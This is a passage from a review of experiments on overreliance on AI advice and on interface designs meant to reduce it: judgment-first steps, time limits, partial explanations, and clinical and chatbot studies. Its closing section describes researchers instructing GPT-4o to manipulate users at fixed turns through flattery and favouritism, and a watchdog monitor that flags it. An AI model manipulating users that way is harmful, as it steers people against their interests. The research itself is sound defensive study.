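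Extra time therefore didn't make people suspicious in general. But the AI was wrong on about a quarter of those other cases, and people seldom disagreed with it there. The errors they caught were the ones the researchers had planted in cases where the student's record clearly pointed to the right answer. More time only helps people use knowledge they already have.

People can't spend 25 seconds on every case, so Rastogi and colleagues worked out where extra time should go. Extra time makes people disagree with the AI more, which helps when the AI is wrong but may do harm when it is right. An AI can't identify which of its answers are wrong, but it can estimate its confidence in each. Rastogi and colleagues proved that, when total time is fixed, the best policy is to give as much as possible to low-confidence cases and as little as possible to the rest. The proof assumes that more time never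 reduces accuracy on low-confidence cases and never increases it on high-confidence ones.

A second experiment tested the policy on 479 people. This time the AI lacked three of the facts that participants could see, so they had something to add. The last column of the table below covers cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| Group | Seconds per case | Correct, all cases | Correct, AI wrong and unsure |
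|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 or 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 or 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Seven extra seconds alone produced a gain of only one point, whereas the effect in the first experiment would predict about seven. This may be because the errors this time were the AI's own mistakes, not reversals of answers it had got right. People improved significantly only when the screen also showed that the AI's confidence was low. Even then, they did far worse on these cases than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI.

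Overall accuracy changed little, as in the meal experiment. People who got more time on the doubtful cases without being told why also agreed less with the AI when its confidence was high (84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for people given equal time on all cases). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was.

### Asking for the advice

On-demand designs rest on the hope that people will ask only when they need help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, provide a hard test of that hope in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that Step 3.5 Flash,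 the language model in the experiments, almost always got wrong. (Stronger models got most of them right, so the experiments are not a measure of how accurate current AI is.)

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent among people who could consult the model if they wished. A repeat of the experiment used stored answers from the model to rule out technical failures, and the rates were 44 and 3 per cent respectively.

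The later experiments introduced payments for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third and fourth experiments differed only in that participants had to request the advice in the third, while it appeared automatically in the fourth.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
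|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Displayed, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Displayed, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Making people ask for advice made little difference to how often they declined. They were correct slightly more often when they had to ask, but the two experiments recruited separate groups, so the comparison was not randomised. Having to ask probably had little effect because nearly everyone asked. With no money at stake, participants in the third experiment requested advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, so they missed very little of it. These questions were unusually hard, though, and people who already have an opinion might ask less often.

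Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was wrong. With no money at stake, there was no penalty for guessing. With money at stake, anyone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right could expect to gain by answering, and someone who believed the AI would have thought so. In the second experiment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Participants may have been acting reasonably on a mistaken belief about the AI, in which case the main thing to correct is that belief.

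The fall in correct answers is more worrying. When no money was at stake, people with access to the AI gave fewer than half as many correct answers as people without it, so the advice must have displaced answers that some of them knew or could have worked out. If they had used the AI only for questions they couldn't answer themselves, they would have given more wrong answers but about as many correct ones.

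Incentives helped in part. They led people to request advice less often (on 4.53 questions instead of 5.27 in the third experiment) and to be correct more often when AI was available. They also raised the share of questions that people declined, though not significantly in the second experiment. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this in three attempts. People with AI still lost much more money. Based on the third experiment's averages, a person would lose about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it. These sums were small, and doctors or lawyers might respond more strongly to the risk of a serious mistake.

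Pham and colleagues' account fits these results fairly well. The film questions were open-ended, so a person with no answer in mind had nothing to compare with the AI's. The experiments don't show whether this happened, because the researchers didn't record which other answers people had considered.

### Leaving out the recommendation

A designer can also show the AI's reasons but withhold its conclusion. Gajos and Mamykina took this idea from research on navigation aids. In one study they cite, people whose map showed only their position found their way as well as people whose map also had turn arrows, and they learned more about the area.

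They applied it to the same meal comparisons as in their judgment-first experiment. Participants read an explanation, for example that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured. Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 60 to 80 per cent correct has made half of the possible gain and scores 0.5. For someone who gets worse, the fall is divided by the first score instead of the possible gain. The table shows learning in each of the three experiments, measured on later questions answered without help. Every participant also answered some questions without the AI and heard only whether the answer was right. The last column shows how much people learned from those questions.

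| AI support | Participants | Learning with AI | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Judgment first, then both | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

An explanation without a recommendation was the only form of AI help from which people learned significantly more than from right-or-wrong feedback, and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. People learned about as much this way as they did on questions where an explanation came as feedback after they had answered. Leaving out the recommendation also did no obvious harm to their decisions. While they had the AI's help, their improvement was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for people who saw a recommendation and an explanation together. Those figures come from separate experiments, so they don't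 show that leaving out the recommendation improves decisions.

This is the best evidence here that a change to the interface made people think about the AI's reasons. It bears only indirectly on overreliance, because the simulated AI was always right. Gajos and Mamykina leave open whether people who process an explanation more carefully would notice when it is false or learn the falsehood. The task also favored the design, because with two possible answers and one relevant fact, users needed only one short inference. A doctor who gets five findings and no diagnosis has to infer much more, and may get it wrong.

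### Leaving out part of the explanation

Partial explanations show only some of the reasons for the AI's advice. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong et al., 2025) reports two experiments on them, one in which people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which they corrected text. People with partial explanations did better than people with none, but worse than people with full explanations.

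This result is a problem for the case for withholding part of an explanation. If having to supply the missing part mainly made people test the reasoning, as designers hope, partial explanations should have beaten full ones. Instead, full explanations did best and no explanation did worst, as we would expect if explanations simply gave people useful information and partial ones gave them less. Partial explanations did better than none, but this doesn't show whether supplying the missing part helped, because partial explanations also add information.

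The tasks may account for the result. When a proposed path's steps and their lengths are on the screen, users can easily check it by adding up the lengths and comparing the total with another route. Readers who see what a correction changed and why can usually tell whether the new sentence is right. In such cases a full explanation makes the AI's mistakes easy to see, and removing part of it only makes checking harder. In the meal experiment, however, the explanations listed flavour scores that nobody could verify by looking at a plate, so people had less reason to read them closely.

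If this is right, full explanations should work better wherever users can check them easily, and withholding part of an explanation might help only where people would otherwise skip the check. Even in those harder cases it may not help, because someone who can't verify a complete argument for a diagnosis may be no better at completing half of one. An experiment to test this would have to vary both how easy the task is to check and how much of the explanation people see. De Jong and colleagues' two tasks were probably both fairly easy to check.

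### Which elements researchers have isolated

Researchers have isolated time more cleanly than any other factor. Park varied an algorithm's speed, and Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, with only 47 participants, varied how long people had with the advice in view. Their second experiment confounded time with information because no group both saw the AI's confidence and got equal time for every case. De Jong and colleagues also isolated the amount of explanation fairly well by comparing full, partial and no explanations.

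The effect of judging before seeing the advice is harder to isolate. Green and Chen randomly assigned people to judge first, but those people also got a second attempt at every case and probably spent longer on each. Either difference could produce some of the benefit, even if committing to an answer has no special effect. A control group would need to wait for the same length of time with the case in view, without having to answer. One of the chatbot experiments in a later section includes such a delay.

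Direct comparisons are missing or too weak for two elements: whether advice is requested or displayed, and whether an explanation comes with a recommendation. Marcoccia and colleagues tested requested and displayed advice on different groups of people. The 2021 experiment did randomise, but it had too few people in each forcing condition to tell the conditions apart. Gajos and Mamykina did not randomly assign people to see an explanation with or without a recommendation, and none of their participants saw a wrong recommendation. Pham and colleagues ask researchers to vary the presence of a recommendation, the type of explanation and the timing separately. Doing so with advice that is sometimes wrong would show whether leaving out the recommendation reduces overreliance or only improves learning.

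## Tests on clinical and other high-stakes judgments

Most participants in the experiments described so far signed up online, had no training in the task and had very little to lose. A doctor using the same interface would know more, which should help her catch the AI's errors, but she would also have firmer opinions. Her mistakes can kill someone, which is a reason to check its advice. Many clinical tasks also have no answer she can verify on the spot. Any of these differences could make cognitive forcing work better or worse.

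Researchers have tested the role of expertise more thoroughly than the role of stakes. They usually call a decision "high-stakes" because of its subject, and in the experiments below no wrong answer could affect a patient. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested veterinary radiologists, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran et al., 2025) tested intensive-care doctors. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan et al., 2022) tested both clinicians and lay people. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) studied meal planning for diabetes and describes its participants as users of a planning tool, not as clinicians.

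### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI

Fogliato and colleagues recruited radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the AI. Nineteen completed the study, with a median of nine years' experience. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. The AI estimated the likelihood of every finding and put a red flag next to those it rated at 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded all their answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise them. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier.

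Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it on 91 per cent of findings, and those who answered before seeing it agreed on 89 per cent. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). Both percentages exaggerate how closely radiologists followed the AI, because it flagged only 11 per cent of findings, and a radiologist who left every answer at the default of "no" would also have agreed with it 89 per cent of the time. Among the flagged findings, which are more informative, radiologists reported 71 per cent as present when they saw the flags immediately and 65 per cent when they answered first.

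Findings near the threshold give the clearest sign that the flag itself influenced people. An estimate of 61 per cent means almost the same as one of 58 per cent, but only the higher one produces a flag. People who saw the output at once reported 20 per cent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. People who answered first reported 25 and 40 per cent, a rise of 15 points. They changed very few answers after seeing the flags, so most of their rise must come from differences between the X-rays. The flag probably accounts for the extra 13 points among people who saw it at once.

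The effect on accuracy was much smaller:

| | AI alone | AI shown at once | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all findings | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Absent findings reported as present | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Correct when the AI was right, clearest findings | – | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, clearest findings | – | 62% | 66% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, but overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7 per cent of the findings were present. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 93 per cent, higher than either group.

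The last two rows cover findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, so the correct answers are more trustworthy. Because each answer is yes or no, anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Overreliance was therefore 38 per cent with immediate advice and 34 per cent with judgment first, while underreliance was 4 and 6 per cent. With so few radiologists, chance could explain both differences. If the differences are real, they match the pattern of the meal experiment. Using the formula (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, judging first would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 94 per cent of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

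The study also offers limited evidence on whether the stakes matter. The lead radiologist had marked findings as critical if the animal would need immediate care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, radiologists reported it 67 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 65 per cent when they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into critical diagnoses. If so, a forcing step would help least with critical findings. But these findings may be easier to see, since the AI missed 9 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent of all findings. The researchers also decided to compare critical and other findings after seeing the results.

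Answering first may have made radiologists take less notice when the AI disagreed with them. They could request a colleague's opinion on any finding. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they requested one 22 per cent of the time when the advice appeared immediately and 9 per cent of the time when they answered first. The estimates are rough because some radiologists never requested a second opinion.

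Extra time could explain part of Green and Chen's result, but it probably doesn't explain the difference in agreement here, because the two groups took about the same time per image (medians of 139 and 152 seconds).

### How readily people give up a first answer

The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of the number that conflicted with the AI. De Brito Duarte and Campos warned about this attachment to one's own answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found something similar among psychologists, who trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations for triage (sorting patients by urgency and need) more when these matched expert judgment.

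The 108 meal planners in Chen and colleagues' experiment behaved very differently. Each answered 20 questions in three stages: alone, then with the AI's bare suggestion, then with the suggestion and one of six kinds of support. The design was therefore judgment-first for everyone. The table counts their answers before and after they saw the bare suggestion.

| First answer → second answer | AI wrong | AI right |
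|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 109 | 1,131 |
| Right → wrong | 94 | 62 |
| Wrong → right | 19 | 200 |
| Wrong → wrong | 264 | 281 |

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion gave people little protection against wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of their 203 initially correct answers (46 per cent). When it was right, they corrected their wrong answers at a similar rate, in 200 of 481 cases (42 per cent). Their accuracy rose from 65 to 68 per cent, while the AI alone was right 78 per cent of the time.

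Expertise may explain the contrast with the radiologists, but the tasks also differed. A radiologist with nine years' experience has more reason to trust her own judgment over an AI's than someone who often plans meals badly. But the radiologists also had 33 answers to reconsider after each click, which took work, and most of those answers were already correct. The meal planners answered one question at a time and had to answer each one a second time.

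In the third stage, 18 people received each kind of support. Chen and colleagues call four of these kinds cognitive forcing functions, but two of the four only displayed information. One showed the AI's confidence beside an estimate of the user's own performance, and the other charted how well the user and the AI had done so far. The remaining two required some thought. One asked users AI-generated questions about the suggestion, and the other asked them to rate their own confidence and estimate the AI's. Neither of these improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.30 and 0.67), whereas displaying confidence did (p = 0.004). Similarly, Rastogi and colleagues found that extra time helped only when the screen also showed that the AI was unsure. However, with 18 people per group, Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a useful effect of the questions. They are also inconsistent about ordinary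 explanations, attributing better accuracy to the text version in the abstract but to the visual version in the results section.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive-care unit

Festor and colleagues came closer to real working conditions by putting 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the doctor prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI's recommended doses, could change the prescription, and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them to the patient. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six dangerously high or low.

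The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations because it also counts doctors who asked for senior help. Overreliance was 17 per cent, far below the level in the meal experiment. The doctors' expertise and the task itself probably explain much of this. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate at which doctors caught them. Every doctor prescribed before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the study had no comparison group to test whether the order made a difference.

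Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI's screen 37 per cent more often when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. Apparently they recognised a dangerous dose from what they already knew. A forcing step that sends people to the explanation would have done little to help these doctors, and they might have missed a less obvious error because they didn't investigate.

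The doctors chose a dose before seeing the AI's, but still changed it in 46 per cent of cases, although the radiologists had hardly changed anything. Experts can therefore revise their first answer, and whether they do may depend more on the kind of answer than on their expertise. A radiologist who changes her mind has to turn a "no" into a "yes", whereas a doctor can move a dose slightly towards the AI's without admitting a mistake, particularly when nobody knows the best dose for a given patient.

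In one of the two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to allowing it.

The nurse's challenge resembles a forcing step in that it interrupted a decision and made the doctor defend it. But a forcing step should leave the conclusion to the user, and the nurse pressed for a reversal. The episode is therefore mainly a test of social pressure. With only 38 doctors, the true rate of giving in could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 per cent. The episode still illustrates a risk for any design that asks people to reconsider. If 83 per cent of doctors have already made the right decision, a prompt reaches about five doctors who are right for every one who is wrong. It does more good than harm only if it changes the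 minds of doctors who are wrong more than about five times as often as it changes the minds of those who are right.

Requests for help were a better safeguard than the nurse. Doctors wanted a senior colleague's opinion in 40 per cent of cases before seeing any advice, 57 per cent after unsafe advice and 36 per cent after safe advice. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70 per cent against 28 per cent). On a real ward, this safeguard works only if a senior colleague is free.

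### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), a study of how psychiatrists respond to decision support for depression, suggested cognitive forcing to encourage critical thinking about AI, but noted that nobody had studied its effects on psychiatric decisions. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested forcing in *Impacts of cognitive forcing and need for cognition*, in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence using recommendations from a biased AI. *AI Watchdog*, which gives the number of participants but not their training, reports that all three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

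The designs' failure to reduce the bias is serious because, if the bias enters through the advice, even a crude design that made people suspicious of everything the AI recommended should have reduced it. A small reduction could still have gone undetected, since an even split of 373 people among three designs and a comparison group would leave only about 93 in each.

Adam and colleagues' earlier experiment shows that clinical training does not by itself protect people from biased advice. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to decide whether to call for medical or police help in mental health crises. Without AI, neither race nor religion affected the decisions. When a biased AI gave recommendations, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The participants answered online, so their decisions had no real consequences. Real responsibility might make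 clinicians more careful, but it might also make them more reluctant to overrule a warning about violence.

The kind of error may explain more than expertise or stakes. In the meal experiment, a person who stopped to look at the photograph could see the rice. A single biased recommendation may contain no visible mistake, because calling the police is sometimes the right response to a crisis. The bias appears only when someone compares calls that are alike except for the man's race or religion. Participants who think hard about one call cannot make that comparison, and may spend the extra time justifying the recommendation. A question prompt might work better if it asked whether they would make the same decision about a white man, since this would at least point them to the right comparison.

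Adam and colleagues found a remedy that required no extra step. They replaced the AI's recommendation with a flag that described the case without telling the person what to do. For example, a flag might warn of possible violence instead of recommending a call to the police. Participants who saw flags from the same kind of biased AI kept their original, unbiased decisions. In *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, an account by MIT EECS, Hammaad Adam says more cautiously that reframing can limit the harm from biased models but not necessarily eliminate it.

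The flags resemble Gajos and Mamykina's explanations, which came without a recommendation. Adam and colleagues' result extends that idea to harmful advice and to clinicians. It suggests that in some tasks, changing what the AI tells people may protect them better than making them wait for it.

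## Experiments with chatbots, drafts and plans

The AI systems in the experiments so far gave one answer at a time, such as an ingredient, a risk or a dose. Much of the AI that people now use at work writes pages of text, or proposes a plan and then carries it out. Someone who gets a three-page draft keeps some sentences, rewrites others and perhaps asks for a new version, rather than simply accepting or rejecting the whole draft.

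Errors are harder to stage in drafts than in the meal experiment, where the researchers only had to make the AI name the wrong ingredient. A draft may leave something out or favour one side, and readers may reasonably disagree about whether that is a mistake. If the AI writes its text live, the planned error may not appear. Some experimenters avoid the problem by using only good advice. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes a test of a forcing step in which ChatGPT gave accurate replies about two puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Such a design can show whether people think harder, but not whether they resist wrong advice.

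Reliance is also harder to score, because a user might copy a false sentence, restate it in her own words, or keep some of the wording but correct the error. The experiments below measure reliance in different ways, so their percentages cannot be compared.

Chatbots help users over many turns. A 30-second wait at each turn would add 14 minutes to a 28-turn conversation, mostly at turns where nothing was wrong.

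### Adding the AI's answer to one's own

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested forcing with text from an older generation of language models. Thirty-four employees of a large company answered questions about staff policies to create training data the company needed for a support chatbot. For each question, they had the policy document and an AI-suggested answer they could edit.

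The researchers used real AI errors. They reviewed 302 conversations and picked eight, four in which the AI had answered correctly and four in which it had hallucinated, giving a plausible answer with no basis in the document. As an example, they cite a question about how long short-term disability leave lasts. Three models gave different answers (26 weeks, 13 weeks, and one month renewable every four months), and the document supported none of them.

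Each participant used one of three designs for half of the tasks. In the judgment-first design, participants wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then submit either one or a mixture. Another design made them read the document before they saw the rest of the task. The last coloured the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's answer, which informs people more than it makes them think.

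Hallucinations significantly lowered the quality of what people wrote, and the forcing designs did not significantly reduce this effect. Answers were better overall when a design was switched on. But people in the judgment-first group used more of the AI's text on the tasks where they did not have to write first, and Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that they were making up for the earlier effort. If so, the comparison overstates the design's benefit, because part of the difference comes from people relying on the AI more when the design was off.

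The study also found that participants who had already written a correct answer often added the AI's answer to it, even when the two conflicted. For example, an employee might correctly write that a benefit lasts 12 weeks, then paste in a sentence that gives 26. People can't make this mistake in a task with a single answer, such as the meal experiment, because they have to choose. A judgment-first design for text therefore needs to make people compare the two versions, since having both on the screen makes it easy to keep both.

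The study was small, with about 11 people per design. It also recorded only whether people used AI text, so a borrowed phrase counted the same as a copied paragraph.

### Measuring influence by similarity

Welzel and Vincent (2026) used a finer measure in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. Forty-seven people read a short story by O. Henry and wrote two responses to it, one analytical and one creative. Each person had an AI suggestion for only one of the responses, which was a complete answer for the analytical task or an outline for the creative task.

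One of Welzel and Vincent's measures applies the flavour-similarity formula from the meal experiment to the words of two texts, so 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same set of words. They also compared the suggestion with the responses of unaided writers, who had never seen it. This gives a baseline, because any two texts about the same story will share some words.

| | Without AI | With AI |
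|---|---|---|
| Analytical task (complete answer): shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| Analytical task: matching sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 |
| Creative task (outline): shared words | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Creative task: matching sentiment | 0.011 | 0.036 |

All these differences were significant except the one for shared words in the creative task. A complete answer influenced people's wording more than an outline did, but the tasks also differed, so the form of the suggestion may not fully explain this. Similarity scores can also miss borrowed ideas. More people reported using the suggestion in the creative task (22) than in the analytical task (15), although it influenced their wording less.

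Because the suggestions contained no errors, writers may have been right to adopt them, so these figures measure influence rather than overreliance.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with a sidebar whose bars show, as a person types, how closely their draft matches the AI text they have consulted. Four students tried it, with no comparison group. One treated the bars as a score to lower. Another decided after seeing the bars that they "could rely more on it". The sidebar doesn't block anything and lets the writer decide how much similarity is too much, so it could raise reliance as easily as lower it.

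### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now show a plan before they produce a draft, partly so that the user can catch a misunderstanding early. But users can accept a plan as carelessly as an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help. The 214 participants reviewed AI work on five writing tasks. They all saw the same plans and drafts, which the researchers had prepared with the language model GPT-4o.

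Three of the plans contained an error, and each draft followed its plan. The plan for a summary of council minutes left out the follow-up actions the user had asked for, and the plan for a news summary included irrelevant steps. The clearest example is a report on user reviews of a note-taking app. Many reviewers complained that the app failed to sync or that reminders disappeared, but the fifth step of the plan was to "emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements". The draft described the app as well received.

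Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. Then came the forcing step, which depended on their group:

- **Assumptions** (45 people). The participant picked at least one step of the plan and chose which assumptions lay behind it, or wrote her own. For the faulty step above, one option was "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important."
- **What if** (50 people). The participant picked the most critical step in the plan, then answered the question "What happens if this step fails or changes?" in a few words. She could write "No impact".
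- **Both** (59 people). She did the assumptions exercise, then the what-if exercise.
- **Control** (60 people). She clicked a button to proceed.

Afterwards, everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. If the feedback showed that a participant had accepted a plan or draft with a planted error, the researchers counted this as overreliance. On the two tasks without errors, they counted an unjustified rejection as underreliance.

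Overreliance was significantly lower in the assumptions group, where it was lowest, than in the what-if group, where it was highest (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size implies a difference of at most about 20 percentage points. Neither of these groups, nor the group that did both exercises, differed significantly from the control group. Underreliance did not differ significantly between any two groups. The abstract states that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the raw comparisons show only that it did better than the what-if exercise, not that it improved on the ordinary interface.

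Even this difference has more than one explanation. Ghosh and colleagues attribute it to the kind of thinking involved, since finding a plan's premises suits the task of reviewing it, while imagining alternatives takes more work. But the assumptions were also more specific, because GPT-4o had written separate ones for every step of every plan, whereas the what-if questions followed one template. The option quoted above also nearly states the error, so participants who read it had a hint that the control group did not get.

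The hint would have helped only participants who opened that step, and they could move on after opening just one, though on average they looked at more. The exercise also suited the council minutes poorly, because the error there was a missing step and participants could examine only the steps that were present.

In separate sessions, 12 people thought aloud as they worked. Several began with the draft and gave little attention to the plan or the source material. Both exercises led people to return to steps and sources they had skipped. This suggests the questions changed how people reviewed the work, although people given the questions in the experiment did not catch significantly more errors than the control group.

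### A conflict between the results and the appendix

The significance tests above treat every judgment as independent, although each person reviewed several pieces of work. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also ran a regression on accuracy that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. The results, given in an appendix, seem to contradict the main text.

| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Accuracy according to the regression | Accuracy if the coding is reversed |
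|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The regression puts the groups in the opposite order from the raw results. Adjusting for people's traits could change the order somewhat, but random assignment should have made the groups fairly similar, so a complete reversal would be surprising. The regression also shows people being more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, whereas in the raw results they were less accurate on them.

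The simplest explanation is that the regression counted wrong judgments as 1 and right ones as 0, which would make its "accuracy" an error rate. Ghosh and colleagues do not say this, and they describe the regression as consistent with the raw results. But they take the low figure for the assumptions group to mean that its members were less likely to misjudge the AI's work, which fits this explanation.

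The regression gives the assumptions group 0.45 times the control group's odds of an accurate judgment (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75, p = 0.002). Taken literally, this means the exercise made people's judgments significantly less accurate. If the coding was reversed, the exercise roughly doubled their odds of being right, which would be a real improvement on the ordinary interface.

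The appendix also reports p = 0.33 for the same two groups after correcting for multiple comparisons. Such a correction could not raise 0.002 to 0.33, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong or mislabelled. Until someone reanalyses the data, the regression is not good evidence for or against the exercise.

### Engagement or mere delay

Green and Chen's judgment-first experiment did not establish how much of the benefit came from extra time. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of engagement from that of delay. In their experiment, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. Afterwards, without AI, they judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

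The chatbot had two modes. In one it would write text on request. In the other it acted as a tutor, helping people develop their own ideas without writing the essay for them. The four conditions differed in access to these modes:

- **Human only.** The writer had no AI.
- **Standard chatbot.** It would write text from the start.
- **Engage-to-Unlock.** The writer began with the tutor. The text-writing mode became available once her draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument, which another AI system checked for.
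- **Time-matched.** The writer also began with the tutor, but the text-writing mode was due to unlock at the moment when a particular Engage-to-Unlock participant had earned it, whatever she herself had written.

| | Human only | Standard chatbot | Time-matched | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 98 | 94 | 107 |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
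| Messages to the chatbot | – | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Flaws found and correctly classified | – | 38% | 45% | 44% |

Participants using Engage-to-Unlock spent about five minutes less judging and five minutes more writing than those using the standard chatbot, so their total time was unchanged. They also copied much less. But the time-matched group copied just as little and wrote for just as long, so having to earn access was not necessary for either effect. Both groups started with a tutor that would not write the essay, which may matter more than when the text-writing mode unlocked. Fewer than half of the Engage-to-Unlock participants who unlocked that mode sent it a message.

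Engagement seems to have increased the number of messages participants sent to the chatbot and sped up their later judgments. Engage-to-Unlock participants finished judging the passages about three minutes sooner than the time-matched group, a significant difference. Su and colleagues suggest that people who had worked out their own position understood the sources better and needed less time to check claims about them.

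They did not catch more errors, however. Overall accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four conditions, with no significant differences. The paper gives more prominence to a measure that counts only the flaws people had noticed. On that measure, Engage-to-Unlock participants correctly identified the type of flaw 90 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent with the standard chatbot. Dividing the last row of the table by these figures shows that both groups had noticed about 49 per cent of the flaws. The time-matched group had noticed about 53 per cent. Engage-to-Unlock may have helped people name a problem they had already seen, but they still missed about half of the flaws.

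The time-matched comparison is also weakened because Su and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and because 34 of its 94 members never got the text-writing mode. Some had finished early, some were paired with a person who had never earned access, and 14 did not get it because of a software fault. The control did succeed in one respect, because waiting had clearly not produced the engagement that the other group had to show. Of the 60 who got the mode, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 of those had written nothing.

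An earlier study, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), compared ways of presenting a language model's advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. People spent longest on the advice when they had to work out the answer from it, but more time did not necessarily go with better reliance.

The essay experiment measured how well people later checked other text, not whether they accepted wrong advice while writing. Checking text is a useful skill for anyone who works with AI, but Engage-to-Unlock users may be no less likely to paste a false sentence from the chatbot into their essays.

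### Warnings during a conversation

*AI Watchdog*, cited earlier for its review of other work, also reports an experiment on manipulation, where the AI steers a person towards a choice through tactics such as flattery, favouritism or slipping in an unrequested topic. The researchers built a monitor that reads a conversation as it happens. It appears on the screen as a cartoon dog, which barks when it detects one of these tactics.

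The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media, with 28 chatbot turns in all. GPT-4o generated the conversation live but was instructed to use a manipulative tactic at ten fixed turns. For example, it praised one hotel as a "boutique gem" and described another nearby in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had worse ratings. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the turns, and each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 meant to be manipulative and 2 of the 99 meant to be neutral.

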